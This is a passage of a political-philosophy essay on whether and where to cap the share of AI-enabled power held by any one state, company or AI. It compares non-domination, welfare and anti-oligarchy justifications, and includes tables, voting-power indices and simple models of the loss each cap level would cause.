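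Pettit now says that "arbitrary" has a descriptive meaning, something like "unchecked". He distinguishes an arbitrary power of interference, which is a power that nobody checks, from a power of arbitrary interference, which sounds like a power to interfere for bad reasons. He thinks people who call the theory value-laden have confused the two. He switched to the language of control because "arbitrary" sounds like "morally unacceptable", and because people also use it for conduct that breaks established rules, although such rules can themselves go against the interests of the people under them.

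Changing the word doesn't settle the matter, and Moen thinks the distinction between controlled and uncontrolled interference is still moralized. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives one reason to suspect this. Hardly any citizen of a large democracy literally controls her government, so a republican may say that a fair share of control is enough, but "fair" is a moral word.

This objection is much weaker when applied to one bloc's power over people in another. A resident of E has no control over A at all, so we can say that A's power over her is unchecked without a theory of fairness. The problem returns when four blocs enforce the cap against A. People in A have some influence over the rules, and deciding whether they have enough requires judging what share would be fair.

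Frank Lovett's earlier work offers a purely descriptive alternative, on which power is arbitrary unless it is reliably constrained by effective rules that everyone concerned knows about. Lovett accepted that even apartheid might stop being domination if officials followed its rules strictly, though it would still be oppressive. This definition would badly weaken the case for a cap. If A held 60 percent and reliably followed its own published rules for dealing with foreigners, it wouldn't dominate anyone, however much the rules favoured A. A more descriptive definition isn't always better for someone defending a cap.

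Even if "arbitrary" just means "unchecked", the argument for a cap still contains moral judgements. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that "plagiarism" is a descriptive term, but "plagiarism is always wrong" is a moral claim. Similarly, Pettit can describe unchecked power neutrally, but he still has to argue that people have a complaint against it. People may also disagree about the list of basic liberties. For example, those who believe that leaving the faith leads to damnation may not want the freedom to leave on that list.

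A defender of a cap can admit that it rests on a moral judgement and still call its justification neutral. Neutrality of justification rules out only judgements that one conception of the good is better than another. "Nobody should live at another's mercy" is a moral judgement about power. Adding that people at another's mercy can't flourish brings it close to a judgement about the good life, so a defender who wants to stay neutral should leave that out.

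### Whose ideals a cap makes harder to pursue

Some conceptions of the good need more power in one place than a cap allows.

A cap conflicts most clearly with ideals of a single rightful authority. In *Monarchy*, from the early fourteenth century, Dante argued that the world needed one emperor to keep the peace. Some believers have hoped for a single religious ruler over all peoples, and some philosophers have thought that the wisest should govern everyone. People could still hold and preach these beliefs under a cap, and a spiritual leader with no chips could have followers in every bloc. But if she persuaded all five blocs to obey her, they would count as a single actor, and the cap would forbid the arrangement even though everybody had agreed to it.

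Other plans need central direction but don't depend on belief in a rightful ruler. A socialist may want one worldwide plan for production, and a federalist may want a world government strong enough to enforce its laws on every state. MacAskill and Moorhouse mention environmentalists who might want most of the reachable universe to permanently remain a nature preserve. To protect a preserve that large, someone would have to be able to stop every other actor from settling it. Five blocs might protect it by treaty, but a single defector with fast spacecraft could ruin the plan, while blocs that wanted to settle would not face that risk.

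On other moral theories, more resources always mean proportionally more value. Total utilitarians, who think the best world is the one with the most total happiness, usually hold such a theory. According to Moorhouse and MacAskill, humanity could affect about 20 billion galaxies, so by that standard even an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of the possible value. A limit on what one actor controls can therefore greatly reduce the value that people with these theories could achieve.

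A cap also makes some ideals easier to pursue. People who want to run their village in their own way, or to be left alone, lose nothing from a cap far above any power they would ever hold.

### A cut from 60 to 30 percent

How much a cap burdens a group depends on how the value the group gets from AI-enabled power rises with its share of that power. If a group can turn power into whatever it values at a fixed rate, a cap that holds it to 30 percent when it would have controlled 60 percent halves the value it gets.

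Suppose a cap cuts a group's share from 60 percent to 30 percent. If value is proportional to share, the group loses half the value it would have achieved. Suppose instead that value levels off according to the formula 1 − *e*^(−share/0.05), where 1 is the most the group could ever achieve. A 5 percent share then achieves about 63 percent of the maximum, and each further 5 points closes about 63 percent of the remaining gap. Under this formula, the cap lowers the group's value from 0.99999 to 0.99752, a loss of only about 0.25 percent.

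The figure of 0.05, which sets how quickly value levels off, is an assumption. At 0.3, the loss is about 27 percent. But for someone who wants a single authority, a share may be worth nothing until it is large enough to rule.

| How value depends on share | Value at 60 percent | Value at 30 percent | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to share | 0.60 | 0.30 | 50 percent |
| Levels off quickly (0.05) | 0.99999 | 0.99752 | about 0.25 percent |
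| Levels off slowly (0.3) | 0.86 | 0.63 | about 27 percent |
| Worth something only above half | 1 | 0 | everything |

The same ceiling, with the same justification, therefore burdens one group 200 times as much as another. A neutral reason for a cap doesn't make its effects neutral, so a defender who says that a cap "leaves everyone free to pursue their own values" is making a claim that the reason doesn't support.

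In everyday life, most people's values seem to level off quickly, since a second million usually matters less than the first. But Moorhouse and MacAskill caution that a theory that sets an upper limit on the value of the whole universe can still be proportional in practice. The universe is probably so vast that humanity can barely change its total value, and any smooth curve looks straight over a short enough stretch. To be satisfied with 30 percent, a person needs a theory that sets a fairly low limit on the value humanity itself can add.

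The cap doesn't always disadvantage people who hold the proportional theory, however. If A had grown to 60 percent, E would have been left with 6.7 percent, but under the cap it has 11. People in E who hold the theory gain about 65 percent, while those in A lose half. If its believers are spread evenly across the blocs, their total share doesn't change. The cap works against the theory itself only if its believers are concentrated in the strongest bloc, or could have become so. But the cap always works against a belief in a single authority, because no bloc may reach the share that authority would need.

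### How far three replies go

The simplest reply is that having no cap also has unequal effects. If A reached 60 percent and nobody could check it, its government could decide which religions and ways of life did well in the other blocs. This reply works against anyone who rejects a cap only because its effects are unequal, since they would have to reject every alternative too. But it doesn't show that the cap's effects are fairer. Without a cap, the burden falls on whoever loses the race, and nobody knows beforehand who that will be, whereas a cap puts part of the burden on ideals that anyone can name today, such as rule by a single authority. Someone who holds that ideal may reasonably prefer a small chance of success without a cap to no chance with one.

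That suggests asking what people would choose if they didn't know which bloc they would live in. Rawls used a similar device, the original position, in which people choose principles of justice without knowing their place in society or their own conception of the good. Suppose someone is equally likely to live in any of the five blocs. Without a cap the blocs hold 60, 13.3, 10, 10 and 6.7 percent, and with one they hold 30, 23, 18, 18 and 11. If the value she places on her bloc's share levels off quickly as the share grows, her expected value rises from 0.88 to 0.96 with the cap, so she would choose it. If the value is proportional to the share, she can expect 20 percent either way and has no reason to prefer either. But if she wants a single authority, she has a one in five chance of living in the ruling bloc without a cap and no chance with one, so she would reject the cap.

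Someone who didn't know which of the first two kinds of values she held would choose a cap, because it might help her and couldn't hurt her. This is a good argument, but it fails if a cap slows growth and leaves the whole world with fewer resources, because the proportional theorist would then oppose the cap rather than be indifferent to it. The original position also won't persuade Dante's followers. Thomas Nagel objected in 1973 that it assumes an individualistic conception of the good, on which the best anyone can wish for is to follow her own path without obstruction. People who think everybody should follow one path have no reason to accept a choice made on those terms as binding.

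Patten would answer that some of these people have no claim to neutral treatment. If someone demands a fair opportunity to live by her own values and also demands policies that deny others the same opportunity, she contradicts herself. This argument applies to a ruler who would impose a faith by force, but not to someone who hopes to persuade everyone to accept one authority freely. If enough blocs can amend the cap, she has a lawful way to get what she wants, though the others might refuse because they could never take the power back. A cap that nobody could amend would leave her no lawful way, so people with unusual values would have a reason to object to it, as would people born later.

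The remaining reply is to compensate the people the cap disadvantages, which works best if they care about resources and not about power as such. Blocs whose values level off could give them land, money or a larger say over some future project. But many resources eventually turn into AI-enabled power, and then the ceiling gets in the way. Suppose a bloc with 23 percent and quickly levelling values is willing to sell 8 points, because it would lose only about 4 percent of what it values. A buyer at the 30 percent limit with proportional values would gain about 27 percent. Both would be better off, yet the cap forbids the sale because the buyer would end up with 38 percent. A republican has a good reason to forbid it, since a stronger buyer could dominate third parties who had no part in the deal, but no compensation within the rules can fully make up for the lost sale.

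Whether anyone owes compensation for a cap also depends on whether justice requires it. Rawls distinguished what justice requires from optional public goods that only some citizens want, and held that the people who want the optional goods should pay for them in proportion to the benefit they receive. Patten's example of an optional good is an expensive lacrosse ground that a council builds with everybody's taxes. If protection from domination were optional in this way, the people who wanted a cap would have to compensate those whose plans it spoiled. If justice requires it, they owe nothing, just as a state owes nothing to a slaveholder who has lost his plantation, though they may still offer something to get an agreement signed. But someone who thinks the world should have one ruler won't give up that belief for money, and the offer may insult her.

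## Working out the cap that each ground supports

Bloc A's 30 percent ceiling was arbitrary. Anyone who defends a cap has to derive its level from the moral ground they rely on, then say which actors the cap binds, what exceptions it allows and when it could end.

### Non-domination and the coalitions that could check A

Republicans want outsiders to be able to stop A. One test is to count checking coalitions, meaning groups of other actors whose combined power exceeds A's. If A holds 60 percent, the other four hold 40 between them, so they cannot form one. If A holds 40 percent, the others hold 20, 15, 15 and 10. No pair can match A, and a group of three can outweigh it only if B joins, because C, D and E together equal A. Under the ceiling, A holds 30 percent and the others hold 23, 18, 18 and 11. B and any other bloc can then outweigh A, as can C and D together.

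The table extends the count to other shares, assuming that the other blocs keep their relative sizes.

| If A's share is below | These blocs could check it |
|---|---|
| 50 percent | B, C, D and E, only if all four join |
| 45.5 percent | B, C and D without E |
| 42.9 percent | Any three that include B |
| 40 percent | Any three |
| 36.8 percent | B with C or D |
| 33.3 percent | B with any other, or C with D |
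| 29.4 percent | Any two |

At 49 percent there is still a check, but any of the four could defeat it by staying out. At 40 percent only B could do so, which means people in E keep their liberties only while B is willing to help. The natural republican level is therefore the highest share at which no single bloc is indispensable, just under 40 percent in this example. Someone who fears that two blocs might stay out would go down to 29 percent, because at 30 percent C and E together fall one point short.

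These figures assume that the side with more power can always stop the side with less. But allies often coordinate badly, and if a coalition needs one and a half times A's power to stop A, the 40 percent level falls to about 31 percent. If half of A's power is enough, because the others need only threaten serious damage, the level rises to about 57 percent. The ratio of power a coalition needs to stop A is what a republican most needs to know, but it is unknown. War games and simulated cyberattacks might give a rough range.

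A possible coalition may not form. In *Balancing on Land and at Sea*, Levy and Thompson (2010) studied five centuries of alliances and found that European states often combined against the strongest power. At the global level, where the leader was a sea power, more concentrated power led to fewer and smaller coalitions against it, and states allied with the leader more often than against it. Levy and Thompson explain that sea powers care more about access to markets than about taking territory from other great powers. If A mainly sells models and cloud services, it may look more like a sea power than a conqueror, and its neighbours may prefer to join it. This is a reason to set the cap lower than the count suggests.

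The cap also has to take effect early enough. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* considers a leader that pulls away through growth alone, without attacking anyone. If economies grow faster as they get larger, one that produces more than half of world output could keep increasing its share. The United States and its allies already exceed half together. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and Forethought reckons that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70 percent. (Its share can't literally rise eightfold from about a quarter, but an eightfold rise in its output relative to everyone else's would give roughly that figure.)

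A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* thinks even a small nation could outgrow the rest of the world if it were years, or perhaps months, ahead in AI and nobody attacked it or cut off its trade. A bloc with 10 percent could then be more dangerous than one with 35 percent. A republican cap would need a rule about speed as well as size, such as a duty to slow down when an actor could pass the limit before others had time to respond.

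A republican cap would bind any actor that outsiders can't control, including an elected government or an AI that answers to nobody, and it would count actors with a joint plan as one. The main exception would be an actor that the people under its power can reliably stop. Nick Bostrom's *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* describes one possible mechanism. Several countries would hold cryptographic keys and regularly send signed messages to an AI company's data centres, which would run only while enough messages arrived. If B, C, D and E each held a key and A's data centres needed two messages, any three of them could halt A by withholding theirs, however large A's share. A republican could lift the cap on A as long as A could neither remove the mechanism nor build data centres without it.

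### Counting decisive votes

The Banzhaf index is another way to compare levels. It treats shares as votes. Lionel Penrose devised it in 1946, and John Banzhaf reinvented it in 1965 to argue that a county board in New York had an unfair voting system. An actor is decisive in a group if the group has a majority with that actor and loses it without. An actor's index is the number of possible groups in which it is decisive, divided by the total of these numbers for all actors.

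With 40 percent, A is decisive in 13 cases. It gives a majority to every group of other blocs except E alone, which would reach only 50 percent with A's help, and all four together, which already have a majority. B, C and D are decisive in three cases each and E in one, so A has 13 of the 23 decisive cases, or 57 percent. With 30 percent, A and B are decisive in eight cases each, and C, D and E in four each. A then has 8 of 28, or 29 percent. The 30 percent ceiling therefore cuts A's power by a quarter and its index by about half.

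But the index is a poor guide to the exact level of the cap. As soon as A passed 40 percent, it could form a majority with any one other bloc, and its index would jump to 64 percent and stay there until it reached half. The capped world also has the same index values as a world where A and B hold 45 percent each and C, D and E split the last 10, because in both worlds A and B can form a majority together, and either can form one with any two of the others. Yet a bloc with 3 percent would be much less able to defend itself than one with 18.

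The index also treats all combinations as equally likely, as if each bloc chose sides by tossing a coin. In *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*, Gelman, Katz and Bafumi (2004) tested this assumption on American and European elections and rejected it. Close results were rarer in large constituencies than coin-tossing would predict, so the standard indexes overstated the power of voters there. This evidence concerns mass elections, but five blocs with long-standing alliances wouldn't choose sides at random either.

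The index may work better when votes are all that people have to bargain with. *Standard Voting Power Indices Work* describes an experiment in which people traded votes in supervised online chat rooms designed to keep out other political influences. Two standard indices, unlike the plain proportion of votes, reflected the power that blocks of votes gave people. But blocs also have armies, trade ties and old grievances. Gelman adds that groups form and leave coalitions in a continuing struggle for voting power, so a single calculation may soon be out of date.

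### Where insurance stops being worth its cost

On the welfare ground, the cap should be set where lowering it by another point would do as much harm through poorer coordination as it would prevent by reducing risk. Coordination matters for safety as well as growth. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* suggests that countries that pool their resources could gain a larger lead, and so more breathing room. Bostrom similarly argues that a leading developer has less freedom to pause and test safeguards when a less cautious rival is close behind.

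This reasoning can also support proposals very different from a cap. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* proposes a project founded by the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and four countries essential to the chip supply chain. Members would ban all frontier training runs outside the project.

A simple model shows how the two losses determine the cap. Let *s* be the share of power that one actor may hold. Suppose the expected loss from disaster is *hs*², where *h* is the expected loss if one actor may hold everything. Suppose the loss from poor coordination is *c*(1 − *s*)², where *c* is the loss if power is completely dispersed. The total loss is smallest when the marginal losses are equal, 2*hs* = 2*c*(1 − *s*), which gives *s* = *c*/(*c* + *h*).

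The insurance calculation supplies some values. There a good ruler's world was worth 1, a capped world 0.8 and a disaster −*k*, with probability *p*. Taking *c* as 0.2 and *h* as the expected loss under one ruler, *p*(1 + *k*), gives these ceilings:

- If *p* is 5 percent and *k* is 3, both losses are 0.2 and the best ceiling is 50 percent.
- If *k* is 9 instead, the ceiling falls to about 29 percent.
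- If *k* is 3 and *p* is only 1 percent, it rises to about 83 percent.

The model also assumes that both losses are quadratic. If they changed at a constant rate, the best answer would be either no cap or complete dispersal. If the risk stayed low until outside checks failed and then jumped, the best cap would usually be just below the jump, close to the republican's cap.

To set the cap properly on welfare grounds, someone would need to know how often unchecked rulers cause disasters, how the risk of war changes with the number of strong blocs, and how valuable coordination is. History offers some evidence about rulers and wars, but all those rulers needed other people's cooperation.

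The welfare ground supports different ceilings for different actors because they pose different risks. A stable democracy might be capped at 83 percent and a reckless dictatorship at 29 percent. The ground would also justify a temporary exception if one actor's lead could prevent a catastrophe, and it would justify ending the cap once its burdens outweighed its expected benefits.

### Where influence starts to pay for itself

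An opponent of oligarchy would set the cap at the share above which an actor gains more from its influence over the rules than it loses to competition. Suppose rivals take 5 percent of a company's share each year, so a company with share *x* loses 0.05*x*. Favours from lawmakers add to its share. A company twice as large can spend twice as much on lobbying and gains twice as much from each favour, so the yearly gain might rise with the square of its share, say 0.2*x*².

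The gain exceeds the loss once *x* passes 25 percent. A company below that point shrinks even if it lobbies as hard as it can afford to, while one above it keeps growing. If competition were twice as strong, the tipping point would move to 50 percent, and if favours were worth twice as much, it would fall to 12.5 percent. Estimating the tipping point requires knowing what companies spend on influence, how much particular favours are worth to them, and how quickly rivals win customers back. Many countries publish records of lobbying and donations, but the value of a favour is harder to find out.

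A company with 2 percent of the world's AI-enabled power might still be able to write the rules of a small country. The cap would therefore have to apply within each political system, to the resources that matter there. It would bind companies, investors and rich families, and count donors who work together as one. It would exempt governments whose citizens have a roughly equal say. Lawmakers could lift it if they found a reliable way to stop people from using resources to buy influence, but they would have to be sure that the people asking them to lift it hadn't bought influence over them.

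### One company that anyone can own

Bostrom's proposal is a useful test because it concentrates AI development while spreading its ownership. In one version, a single American company, AGI Corp, leads development. Governments help it get far ahead by subsidizing it and restricting rivals' access to chips, and it buys up competitors. People and governments around the world can buy its shares, perhaps up to 20 percent for any one country. Bostrom doesn't choose between this version and one with several companies, and he offers the model mainly for the period before full superintelligence.

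He argues that it would be fairer than an American government project, which would exclude 95.8 percent of the world's people. He compares the two with the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 for perfect equality to nearly 1 when one person owns everything. A government project would score about 0.96 even if all Americans had an equal stake, whereas world stock ownership scores perhaps 0.90 to 0.92. But the Gini coefficient measures how evenly people own something, not whether they can stop whoever runs it.

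Almost half the world's wealth belongs to the richest 1 percent, who could buy most of the votes. Bostrom also notes that three asset managers, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, control about 25 percent of the votes in the large American companies of the S&P 500. He compares them to elected representatives, but people usually choose an index fund for its low fees, and few know how it votes. The 20 percent limit applies within the company, whose own power is not capped. If votes followed shares, three countries at the limit could together control the company.

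Bostrom answers the danger of concentrated power by arguing that the company and the American government would each have substantial power and could block the other. This arrangement protects outsiders only if one of the two takes their side. Other governments could seize data centres on their own territory as a last resort, or use the keys described above.

### Verdicts on five cases

The table compares this company with four other cases. The ten firms together hold 90 percent, and the two equal blocs hold 45 percent each.

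| Case | Non-domination | Welfare | Opposition to oligarchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind AI that rules alone | Forbid, unless people can stop it | Allow if its kindness is certain enough | No objection, unless a few people direct it |
| Elected government with 60 percent | Forbid, because people abroad can't check it | Allow if abuse and capture are unlikely enough | Allow, unless its voters are a small minority of the world |
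| Ten cooperating firms with 9 percent each | Forbid if they have a joint plan they could use against others | Depends on whether they cooperate on safety or on exploiting customers | Forbid if they shape the rules, with or without a joint plan |
| One dominant AI company with widely spread shares | Forbid, unless outsiders hold switches that work | May allow, since its lead gives it time to be careful | Forbid while votes follow wealth |
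| Two equal blocs that together control everyone else | Forbid, because only one can check the other | Doubtful, since neither rules alone but they may go to war | Forbid if few people direct them; otherwise unclear |

A republican is most likely to be alone in supporting a cap when the power belongs to an elected government. Someone who reasons from welfare may trust that government more than any other actor with as much power, and an opponent of oligarchy may welcome its strength.

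The opponent of oligarchy has the simplest complaint about the ten firms, because it doesn't depend on their having a joint plan. All ten would comply with a 30 percent ceiling on single actors. If one other actor held the remaining 10 percent, any six of the eleven would form a majority, and each firm would have a Banzhaf index of only 9 percent. A republican's complaint would depend on how the firms cooperate. An agreement to test one another's models gives them no power over anyone else, but a committee that decides which countries may buy their services does.

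The two equal blocs would fail the republican test even if they hated each other, because people in C, D and E would be safe from A only while B chose to resist it. A welfare calculation could count for or against this arrangement, since the two rivals might restrain each other for centuries or fight a war worse than the rule of either.

### Does combining the grounds help?

Combining all three grounds for a cap helps only in cases where they give the same verdict. Suppose each has an even chance of being sound and they are independent. The chance that at least one is sound is then 87.5 percent, but if only non-domination rules out the elected government, the chance that a sound ground does so is still 50 percent. The grounds also aren't independent, because the republican and welfare cases both depend on the forecast that some actor would otherwise break away. Welfare can also count against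 a cap, when one actor's lead would make everyone safer.

Non-domination supports a cap of just under 40 percent for every actor, welfare supports 50 percent when *p* is 5 percent and *k* is 3, and opposition to oligarchy supports 25 percent for companies. All three grounds justify stopping a company with 55 percent, but only non-domination justifies stopping a state with 45 percent, and only opposition to oligarchy justifies stopping a company with 35 percent. On these figures, none of them justifies stopping a state with 35 percent, although the 30 percent ceiling forbids it. Citing all three grounds for that ceiling would therefore overstate its support.

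States often sign the same treaty for different reasons, and they could agree to a cap in the same way. This would cause trouble if A asked for an exemption after thirty years of decent behaviour. That record is a good reason to lift the cap if its purpose is welfare, but almost no reason if its purpose is non-domination. A preamble that named both purposes would give A an argument for the exemption and E an argument for refusing it.

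A better way to combine the grounds is to give each a separate role. Non-domination could rule out any share of 40 percent or more and leave the choice below that open. If a welfare calculation favoured 50 percent, the cap would then be just under 40 percent, the highest level permitted. Opponents of oligarchy could add a lower limit on companies within each country. Each number would then have a single reason behind it, so anyone who wanted to change it would know which claim to dispute. The drawback is that someone who cares only about welfare would have to accept a lower cap than she thinks best, for a reason she may not share.
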